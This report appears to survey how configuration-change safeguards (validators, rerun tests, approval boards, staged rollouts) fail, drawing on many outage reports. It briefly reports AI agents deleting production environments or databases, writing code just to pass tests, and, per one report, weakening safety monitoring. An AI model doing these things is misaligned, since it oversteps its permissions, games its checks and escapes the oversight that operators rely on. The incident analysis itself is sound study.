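In 2015, Tang and colleagues at Facebook described how the company managed its configuration. A compiler generated most of the files from engineers' programs. Automation made about 89% of the changes to the remaining files, according to BestHub.

The passages that The Morning Paper quotes describe four safeguards. The compiler ran validators, which tested the new values against rules that engineers had written. Another engineer then reviewed the change as if it were program code. If the change affected the website, automated tests ran in a sandbox. A staged rollout might then try the change on 20 servers, followed by a cluster of thousands. Each stage had its own criteria for passing, such as requiring that users of the test servers not click on links much less often than other users.

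Some errors still reached production. Continuous Delivery 2.0's *Facebook Configuration Management (Six)*, a summary of the same paper, reports that configuration played a part in 16% of the high-impact incidents over three months. Some of the errors were simple mistakes such as typos. Others were settings that caused trouble only under a load that was hard to predict, or valid settings that exposed a bug in the program. A reviewer is unlikely to catch these last two kinds by reading the file, because nothing in it looks wrong. In one case the staged rollout rejected a change, but the engineer ignored the rejection and the software crashed.

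The 16% is a share of incidents, so it does not show how often a faulty change got past the safeguards. Suppose Facebook had 50 high-impact incidents in those three months and made 3,000 configuration changes a day. Eight incidents would then have come from about 270,000 changes, or about one incident per 34,000 changes. That rate still would not show how well the safeguards worked, because nobody knows how many of the changes were faulty.

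### Changes that skip a check

The company, now called Meta, later added the regional test that stopped the login failure. Meta reports that about 5% of its configuration changes went through that test at the start of 2024, and that the share passed 15% within months. Most of the changes that skipped the test came from automation. The test had prevented at least half a dozen major outages in about two years. Two outages in 2024 were serious enough to reach the press, and both began with changes that had gone to production without sufficient validation.

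The share of dangerous changes that a check stops therefore depends on both its catch rate and its coverage. If a test catches 90% of the dangerous changes it runs on but runs on only 15% of all changes, and the danger is spread evenly, it stops 13.5% of the dangerous ones. Meta's protection was probably better than its coverage suggests, since a company can enrol its riskiest systems first. Separate automatic health checks covered over 80% of the services whose failure could cause a large problem.

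Meta also measures false alarms in those health checks with a program that regularly runs each check on a change to a setting that no service reads. Such a change cannot break anything, so every rejection is a false alarm. If a check raises too many, Meta skips it until it improves. This cut the average failure rate of individual checks by more than two-thirds, and Meta knows of only one large problem that a skipped check might have caught. The method would work equally well for changes drafted by a model, because nobody needs to know which drafts are faulty. However, it detects only false alarms caused by noisy measurements, so it would not reveal a policy rule that is too strict.

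### Software tests rerun with the new settings

Valid settings that expose a program bug are easier to catch by running the program. *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) developed a method that reruns a program's existing tests with the values about to go live. Xu and Legunsen had earlier tried this method on 45 known faults.

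Many existing tests work only with particular values, so the researchers had to find out which settings each test could check. Their tool tried a few other valid values for each setting, for instance by doubling a number or changing "true" to "false". If a test failed on a valid value, the tool stopped using that test for that setting. This produced 7,974 usable tests for five open-source data systems.

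One of these tests, on the database HBase, exposed an undocumented limit. Lowering the maximum number of web-server threads from 10 to 5 kept the web server from starting, because a separate library that HBase relies on needed six threads on the test machine. The value 5 looks reasonable, no schema check would reject it, and an approver would have to know the library to object.

Sun and colleagues then reproduced 64 failures that users had reported, and ran tests built from the program version in which each failure had occurred:

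| Cause of failure | Failures | Caught by the generated tests | Caught after researchers edited some tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong setting | 51 | 41 | 51 |
| Valid setting that exposed a bug | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Total | 64 | 51 (79.7%) | 62 (96.9%) |

The 79.7% is a better guide to what a gate would achieve than the result for the edited tests, because the researchers made those edits after they knew which settings had caused the failures. The generated tests did slightly worse on 1,055 wrong values that the researchers planted, catching 71.6% and missing 300. In about a quarter of the misses, the program had corrected or hidden the bad value, so there was no effect to detect. In the rest, the tests either never triggered the fault or did not check for its consequences.

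The tests found nine faults in seven of 92 configuration files from publicly available software packages, and Sun and colleagues report no false alarms. But 60 of the files also failed tests because their values suited a different machine or an older version of the program. The researchers reasonably count these failures as real mismatches. A company whose test environment differs from production would still see them as false alarms, so the method needs a close copy of the production system.

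The study predates models that draft configuration. Its tests run the program itself, so the same tests can check settings written by a model, but the catch rate might differ if models make different kinds of mistakes than people do.

### Approval by an outside board

Many companies require a change advisory board or a senior manager to approve changes before they go live. *Streamlining change approval* summarises surveys by DORA, a research programme on how organisations build and run software. DORA's 2019 survey found that approval by people outside the team slowed delivery. It found no evidence that such approval was associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure in production.

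Forsgren, Humble and Kim reported similar results from earlier surveys in *Accelerate*. Outside approval was associated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures, but was not correlated with the change fail rate. They concluded that outside approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all." Forrester's *The New Change Management* describes a separate survey in which sending every change to a board was not correlated with availability or failure rates, although effective change management in general was strongly correlated with availability.

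Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, has also questioned these boards. It found that boards had approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some firms' boards rejected nothing in 2019, according to a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. High approval rates are only limited evidence against the boards, because engineers who expect hard questions may fix or withdraw weak proposals before the meeting.

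### Why a correlation between firms cannot settle the matter

The surveys compare firms that differ in many ways besides their approval process. A bank with forty-year-old systems is more likely to have a change advisory board than a young software company, and its changes may also be more likely to fail. Firms also sometimes introduce a board after a series of failed deployments, as Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* acknowledges.

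A useful board could therefore appear useless in a survey. Suppose 20% of changes would fail at firms with fragile systems without a board, and a board reduces this to 15%. If firms with modern systems have no board and a 15% failure rate, the survey will find no difference, even though the boards prevented a quarter of the failures at the firms that had them.

Release size complicates the comparison further. DORA argues that slow approval leads teams to release their work in larger batches, which are riskier. If each of ten changes has an independent 1% chance of failing, a release that combines them has a 9.6% chance of failing. A firm that batches its changes will then record a much higher failure rate for the same work. Boards may do harm by causing larger batches, or they may catch enough faults to offset the effect. The surveys also rely on respondents' reports about their own organisations,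 and a firm with a formal process may record its failures more carefully.

The finding on speed is more convincing, since waiting for a meeting takes time. The surveys give reason to doubt that boards prevent failures, but Forsgren and colleagues go too far when they say that outside approval is worse than none. To establish that, someone would have to randomly assign similar changes within the same company to approval or no approval.

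DORA recommends peer review, in which a colleague on the same team reviews each change while the work is in progress, with the discussion and approval recorded in the team's development tool. This satisfies the rule that nobody may approve their own change. A board usually sees the change later, and its members may not work closely enough with the system to understand the consequences. DORA would keep boards for coordinating teams and for decisions that weigh speed against business risk, and would give high-risk changes extra scrutiny.

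The surveys give reason for caution about gates that send every machine-generated configuration to a manager or committee who doesn't know the system, but not about approval by someone who does. Zdyb's firewall workflow has both kinds of approval, and on this evidence the engineer's is more valuable.

### Stripe's automatic rollbacks

Some companies rely heavily on checks that run after release. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, paddo (2026) reports that Stripe released its payments software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases (18.4%). These were releases of program code, not configuration, but a staged rollout works the same way for both.

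At Stripe, a change must first pass about 1.4 million tests and a trial with artificial traffic, according to the company's annual letter for 2023 (Stripe, 2024). It then goes to one production machine, followed by 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20% of real traffic, while software monitors 55,000 measurements. If any of them looks abnormal, the system withdraws the machines running the new code and sends the traffic to an older version.

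The letter's account of reliability does not contain paddo's two figures, 5,978 and 18.4%. According to the letter, one core service receives new code about 400 times on a typical day, which would come to more than 100,000 times a year. The 5,978 must therefore come from another year or a different way of counting releases, and the 18.4% should not be applied to the process in the letter.

paddo points out that even if the figures are exact, nobody outside Stripe knows how many of the 1,100 rollbacks were false alarms. The share of releases that were faulty and caught could therefore be anywhere from almost none to 18.4%. With 55,000 measurements, there could be many false alarms. If each measurement had an independent one-in-a-million chance of looking abnormal during a sound release, about 5% of sound releases would be rolled back unnecessarily. Stripe may consider this acceptable, because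 an unnecessary rollback takes up some of an engineer's time, while a missed fault can stop customers' payments.

### Unreviewed changes and incidents in 2026

Two sets of figures from 2026 concern AI-written code more directly. paddo reports that Faros AI found a 31.3% rise in changes merged without any review, based on the work records of 22,000 developers. In a June 2026 New Relic survey of 200 engineering leaders, 94% rated AI-generated code as better than human-written code at review, and 78% reported more production incidents traceable to AI-generated code.

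Faros AI sells tools for measuring engineering teams, and New Relic sells software for monitoring live systems, so both benefit commercially if customers worry about what AI-written code does in production.

The Faros figure is a relative increase, so its importance depends on the starting point. A rise of 31.3% could take the unreviewed share from 3% to about 4%, or from 30% to about 39%. If the figure counts changes instead of measuring their share, it might have risen only because developers made more changes of every kind. Some of the unreviewed changes may also have been trivial or never reached production.

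New Relic's 78% is a share of leaders, not of changes. A company that had almost no AI-written code two years ago and now has a great deal will trace more incidents to it even if that code is safer than what people write. Together, the two answers suggest that code can look good to a reviewer and still fail later, which fits the laboratory finding that reviewers miss about half of planted faults. But as paddo notes, neither dataset links a reviewed change to its later failure, so neither shows whether review would have prevented the incidents. They also don't separate configuration from program code.

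### Sign-off or tests alone

Companies disagree about whether people should review what AI agents produce. The Playbook's *Software Factories*, a guide for company founders, reports that StrongDM, which makes software for controlling access to computer systems, prohibits people from writing or reviewing code in its automated development.

StrongDM replaces review with scenarios, which are tests of how the finished software should behave when someone uses it. Its agents work against imitations of the outside services the software depends on, so tests can include failures and unusual responses without affecting the real services. The company recognises that agents may write code only to satisfy the tests, and warns that "return true is a great way to pass narrowly written tests", meaning that a program can pass by always giving the expected answer. The Playbook therefore advises keeping the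 scenarios where the agents cannot read them.

Replit's agents build software for its customers, and in 2025 an agent deleted a customer's production database. Replit's chief executive called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible." According to The Playbook, the company then separated development databases from production ones and began to require several steps of human approval for destructive operations.

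The two policies conflict less than they seem to, because they address different risks. StrongDM's rules are about writing code, which a company can test repeatedly and withdraw if it is bad. Replit's approvals apply to actions that may be impossible to undo. paddo lists other such actions, including sending an email, moving money or removing a database column that an older version of the program still needs. The Playbook, which presents StrongDM as a model, also recommends a human decision before any irreversible action.

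StrongDM's approach still depends on human judgement, since someone has to decide which scenarios matter. For configuration, a scenario could require that an auditor can open a 300-day-old log. A simulated storage service with an adjustable clock could test this in seconds, which neither an ordinary sandbox nor a staged rollout can do. But if nobody thinks to write that scenario, there is no later reviewer who might ask about it.

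The Playbook gives no failure rates for either company's policy. A company with enough changes could measure how human approval affects failure rates by randomly assigning low-risk, reversible changes to merge with or without it. The test would take a long time because failures are rare. If 1% of changes failed without approval and 0.5% with it, the company would need about 4,700 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

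## Incident reports of faulty configuration that passed its checks

Engineers can learn from single cases even when failures are too rare for a statistical comparison. After a large outage, the operator often publishes a report on what changed, which checks the change passed and what it has added since. People or ordinary programs produced nearly all the configuration in the reports below, so these cases are evidence of how gates fail but not of how often drafting models make mistakes.

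### CrowdStrike: a validator with the wrong field count

CrowdStrike's security software runs on customers' computers and watches for attacks. The company regularly sends it new detection rules, which are configuration data, not program code. Each rule holds patterns that the software compares with activity on the computer. In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a type of rule whose definition had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values for comparison.

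According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the rules had 21 fields, but the software had only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch went unnoticed partly because the tests, and the first rules sent to customers, had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never read the missing value. On 19 July 2024, the company released a rule with a specific pattern in that field, and the software tried to read a 21st value, past the end of its list. Part of the software runs in the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer.

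An automated validator had passed the rule. The validator and the form in which CrowdStrike's engineers wrote rules both relied on the same written definition, so both contained the same error. Loading the rule into the real software would have exposed the fault, but CrowdStrike had done this only with a test rule for the new type, not with each later rule.

CrowdStrike corrected the count, stopped the software from reading past the end of the list, and added tests that put a real pattern in every field. It also began testing each new rule before release and releasing rules in stages. A staged rollout could have spared most customers, though it would not have prevented the first crashes.

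### Google Cloud: blank policy fields

Google Cloud checks each request from a customer's programs against policies, including quotas on how much the customer may use. On 29 May 2025, Google added a new kind of quota check to the program that does this. It released the change region by region, but the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy appeared. No such policy appeared during the rollout, so the code that later failed was never tested there.

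On 12 June, a policy with unintended blank fields entered the system, which copied it around the world within seconds. The new code could not handle blank fields, so the program crashed repeatedly in every region. Google's full report, reprinted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), does not identify the policy's author. A summary of the first statement from Google Cloud (2025) gives the cause as an "invalid automated quota update", so the policy was probably machine-generated.

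Google's engineers had built in a switch to turn off the new code. They found the cause within 10 minutes and had applied the switch everywhere within 40. One large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because the restarting programs overloaded a database. A check for blank fields would have been the simplest way to stop the policy, but Google doesn't mention one in its report.

Google promised to copy such data in stages, leaving time to detect problems, and to keep new features off by default. It also said that requests would go through if the quota check itself failed. That is reasonable for quotas, but doing the same when a permission check fails could let in unauthorized users.

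Blank values have caused other incidents. In 2023, Google's operators left a parameter blank while setting up a customer's private cloud, and an internal tool gave the cloud a default term of one year. According to Google Cloud, nobody knew of this effect at the time. The system deleted the cloud in May 2024.

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites, had a similar problem in February 2026. A new cleanup program was supposed to find blocks of internet addresses that customers wanted to remove, but it sent the filter `pending_delete` without a value (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). The server ignored the empty filter and returned every block that customers had brought to the service, and the program began deleting them. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total, before an engineer stopped it.

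The cleanup program had passed code review and tests, but the tests followed the steps a customer would take and did not cover the program running by itself. Cloudflare plans to define the filter's permitted values more strictly and to halt any process that withdraws too many addresses at once. The second measure would also work if a future faulty deletion had a different cause.

### Azure Front Door: valid settings and a delayed crash

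Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service, directs visitors to its customers' websites through more than 200 locations worldwide. When a customer changes a setting, a program translates it into internal data. A protection system called ConfigShield then releases the data in stages, checking the servers' health at each stage. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, describe two outages in October 2025 that happened despite these safeguards.

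On 29 October, two versions of the translation program processed a particular sequence of customer changes and produced data that the servers could not handle safely. Tiwari and colleagues later traced the defects to Microsoft's own programs, and paddo notes that Microsoft called the settings "valid and non-malicious". Microsoft had earlier described the trigger as an "inadvertent tenant configuration change" (a tenant is a customer), as quoted by InfoQ (2025), which sounds like someone's mistake.

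The servers loaded the data and reported success. They crashed later, while clearing old data in the background, because of a bug in how they counted the data still in use. By then the change had passed every health check and reached the whole network. The system had also saved it as the "last known good" version, the copy it would use for a rollback. The disruption lasted nearly nine hours, according to InfoQ. Recovery was slow partly because crashed servers had to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations, which took about four and a half hours.

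In the earlier outage, on 9 October, ConfigShield at first blocked the faulty data. Engineers then cleaned up the stuck data by hand, which bypassed ConfigShield and let the data spread beyond the first test sites. The outage mainly affected Europe and Africa.

Microsoft has since closed the manual route, so cleanups go through the same stages as other changes. Servers now finish all processing before they report success, which should expose this kind of fault within ten seconds. The company also added stages and longer waits. Changes that had taken 5 to 10 minutes to reach the whole network then took about 45, a significant delay for a customer trying to block an attack.

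Microsoft also planned to put a separate process, called Food Taster, on every server by January 2026. It loads each new configuration first and serves no customers, so a crash there does no harm. This would catch data that the server cannot process, but not a setting that sends visitors to the wrong website, because that setting would load normally.

Health checks caused problems in other Azure services in September 2026, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). On 30 September, an update restarted gateways that connect customers' networks to Azure. The system marked the gateways as healthy before they had recovered their configuration, so the update moved on to their backups, and some customers lost both a gateway and its backup. After about 30 minutes, the gateways restored their last known good configuration from a local copy.

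The day before, the opposite mistake had prolonged an outage of Azure's AI services in Sweden. A health check restarted parts of a supporting service whenever they could not reach their database. The database was healthy, but a surge of requests had used up the available connections. Each restart left fewer parts to handle the requests, so the false alarms worsened the overload.

### Cloudflare: an oversized generated file

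Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to classify website visitors as people or bots. Every five minutes, a program writes a new configuration file that lists the features (traits of a request) the model should use. Cloudflare sends the file quickly to its whole network to respond to new kinds of attack.

On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on the database that supplies the list. The change was correct, but an old query in the file-writing program worked correctly only with access to one set of tables. It now had access to two, so it returned duplicate entries. According to Cloudflare (2025), the model normally used about 60 features, and the servers' software had a limit of 200. The new file exceeded that limit, but Cloudflare also says the file doubled in size, and doubling alone would not take 60 features past 200.

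The limit was a kind of check, and it detected the oversized file. But the software had no instructions for handling it, so it crashed, and visitors to many websites saw error pages for about three hours. At first the network kept failing and recovering because only some parts of the database had the new permissions, so good files alternated with bad ones. The engineers suspected an attack. They eventually stopped the program and sent out an older file by hand.

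Nobody had written or reviewed the bad file, and the people who changed the permissions had no obvious reason to think about bots. Cloudflare's first listed remedy was to check the files its own programs generate as strictly as files from users. The same advice applies to a drafting model's output, even when it comes from inside the company.

A second outage followed on 5 December, before Cloudflare had finished its improvements. Engineers were gradually rolling out a larger memory buffer to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw. An internal testing tool did not support the larger size, so they turned the tool off through a system that sends settings to every server within seconds. This smaller change triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years, and sites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for about 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare (2025).

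### Snapstone

In 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had completed the work that would have prevented both outages. Its main new tool, Snapstone, packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors the network's health and automatically reverses the change if something goes wrong. Cloudflare's teams could already do this, but each had to build its own process, and many did not. Now a team can use Snapstone for any kind of configuration, from a generated data file to a single switch.

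Cloudflare also changed how a server handles a file it cannot read. The server keeps using the previous file. If it has none, it either runs with reduced functions or stops, depending on what was chosen in advance for that product. For the bot model, it would let traffic through, since a few unwanted bots do less harm than an outage.

Finally, Cloudflare wrote down its engineering rules in what it calls the Codex. An AI reviewer checks code against these rules and requires an extra human review when it finds a possible violation. One rule forbids the kind of unhandled error that crashed the servers in November. Cloudflare says the rules would have stopped the faulty code behind both outages. That is plausible, but Cloudflare wrote the rules knowing what had gone wrong, so the claim does not show how well the reviewer would catch a new kind of mistake.

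Snapstone covers most, but not all, internal configuration changes. It also depends on health measurements, so a fault that causes damage only after the last stage could still get through, as happened at Azure. The February outage came from this improvement work itself, because the cleanup program was meant to replace a risky manual task. Cloudflare has also given more engineers emergency access for use during outages. This should speed up repairs, but the access needs its own limits so that it does not become another way around the gate.

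### Anthropic's April 2026 report

Some faulty changes leave a service running but make its output worse. In early 2026, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that the quality of its answers had declined. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to a default setting, a bug in the code and an instruction in the system prompt, the text that tells a model how to behave.

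On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to shorten delays. Its tests had shown slightly lower quality and much faster answers for most tasks. Users preferred the higher quality, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. The setting worked as intended, but Anthropic had misjudged what users wanted, which a technical check could not have determined.

A change made on 26 March introduced the bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to save computing costs. Instead, it deleted that reasoning at every later turn, so the model continued without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change was to program code rather than configuration, but Anthropic lists an unusually long series of checks that it passed: several human and automated code reviews,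 tests of individual parts and of the whole product, automated verification, and use by its own staff.

The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce internally. Apparently none of the checks left a session idle for an hour and then examined what the model had retained, so the number of checks was a poor measure of the protection they gave. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

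Afterwards, Anthropic ran its automated review tool on the faulty change again. The tool found the bug with Claude Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. This is encouraging evidence that a newer model can catch what an older one misses, but it concerns a single bug. The engineers also knew by then which parts of the company's code the tool needed to see, and Anthropic does not report how often either model raises false alarms. Anthropic is now giving the tool access to more of the surrounding code.

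On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more, and set a stricter limit on text between actions. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic now runs broad tests on each model when it changes the system prompt, and examines the effect of each line. It also promised waiting periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might reduce quality. But paddo points out that showing a change to 5% of users for six hours won't reveal a problem that surfaces only in complaints three weeks later.

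A fault in the configuration around an AI model can also cause an ordinary outage. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change to the safety filter for Google's Gemini models caused errors for almost two hours, according to Google Cloud (2026). Engineers reversed the change, and the company said it would add mandatory validation checkpoints to its rollouts.

### The AWS disruption and the Kiro agent

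In December 2025, a disruption hit Cost Explorer, a tool that Amazon Web Services customers use to track their spending. The Decoder reports that four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times it lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. The agent reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, Kiro normally needs approval from two people, but here it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected.

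Amazon rejects the newspaper's account. It attributes what it calls a brief interruption to "user error", a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the disruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and that the newspaper's claim of a second incident at AWS is "entirely false". Amazon also calls the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

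Both sides describe permissions that were too broad, so they disagree more about blame than about the mechanism. Amazon is right that such permissions are dangerous whoever holds them. But if the reports are accurate, the agent also chose a drastic repair, and an engineer with the same access might have chosen a smaller one. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which is sensible under either account because an approval rule for the agent does not help if the agent can act with an engineer's permissions.

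OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

### The outages of November 2026

Roda's *When nobody checks the work* describes two large outages in November 2026 that neither Microsoft nor US aviation officials have linked to AI. On 12 November, Microsoft's online office services failed worldwide for about a day. The company's early explanation is that a network upgrade had introduced a fault, which stayed dormant until a later change exposed it. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures nationwide for more than four hours. A contractor was replacing copper lines with fibre when a router began flooding other routers with traffic. The FAA's backup communications ran on the same network, so they gave no independent protection.

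AI reportedly had an indirect role in some other outages that month. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that engineers were rushing to fix security flaws that AI had found, and that some of the fixes caused failures. Banks and the National Security Agency reportedly blamed such fixes for their own outages (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes for AI-found flaws*). Urgent fixes leave less time for a gate's checks, even if no model drafts any configuration.

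### Four kinds of cause

Four causes account for most of these failures:

- Missing value: someone or something left a value blank, and the software handled the blank badly.
- Wrong check: a check ran, but it tested the wrong thing or stopped too soon.
- Hidden software defect: the configuration exposed a bug that was already in the program.
- Change outside the gate: the change took a route that skipped checks the operator already used for other changes.

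Most of the incidents had more than one cause:

| Incident | Who or what made the change | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Engineers | Wrong check, hidden defect |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Probably a program | Missing value, hidden defect, outside the gate |
| Azure, 9 October 2025 | Engineers, by hand | Hidden defect, outside the gate |
| Azure, 29 October 2025 | A program, from customers' settings | Wrong check, hidden defect |
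| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | A program | Hidden defect, outside the gate |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | Engineers | Hidden defect, outside the gate |
| AWS, December 2025 | Reportedly an AI agent | Outside the gate |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | A program | Missing value, wrong check |
| Anthropic's bug, March 2026 | Not disclosed | Wrong check |

Six of the nine incidents involved a hidden defect. paddo draws the same lesson from a partly different set of outages, which were triggered by configuration or automation but also required a software fault. Finding such a fault requires running the program with the new values, as Sun and colleagues did in their tests, and running it long enough for delayed effects to appear. This is true whoever wrote the values, but a model that drafts more changes, or more unusual ones, will probably expose more of these defects.

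A wrong check can also disable a backup. In October 2026, a British data centre lost its outside power, and a controller should have started the generators. According to Google Cloud, the controller checked for voltage on a second cable, which was still live but which engineers had disconnected from the building for repairs. Because it detected voltage there, it did not start the generators. The standby controller ran identical logic and failed the same way. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, even separately written programs failed on the same inputs.

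The four causes do not cover the AWS outage of October 2025. According to paddo, two copies of a program that manages internet addresses were running at the same time. One copy stalled, then applied an old plan after the other had applied a newer one. The other copy's cleanup then deleted the record that had just gone live. The old plan may have been sound when the program made it, so it needed another check just before use, like the one Terraform runs on saved plans.

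### Why incident reports cannot give a catch rate

One can't calculate a gate's catch rate from incident reports alone, because they describe only the faults that got through, not how many the gate stopped. Suppose two companies each publish five reports in a year. If one company's gate stopped 995 other faults and the other's stopped five, their catch rates were 99.5% and 50%, but the reports would look the same.

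Incident reports also leave out many of the faults that passed checks, because companies usually publish reports after outages that customers noticed. The audit-log bucket with the 36-day retention period would probably never appear in one, because it doesn't make anything crash. The table above therefore probably overstates the share of faults that make software crash, rather than do the wrong thing while still running.

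The table also can't show whether AI-written configuration is safer or more dangerous than other configuration. Only one row reportedly involves an AI agent, but nobody has published how many comparable changes agents made without trouble. Operators also don't always disclose whether a person or a model wrote a change, and they may have legal or commercial reasons to prefer one explanation.

The outage of 9 October 2025 is a rare published case in which a check caught the faulty configuration. ConfigShield stopped the faulty data within two days of a program creating it. Microsoft would probably never have published a report about it if the engineers had left the block in place.
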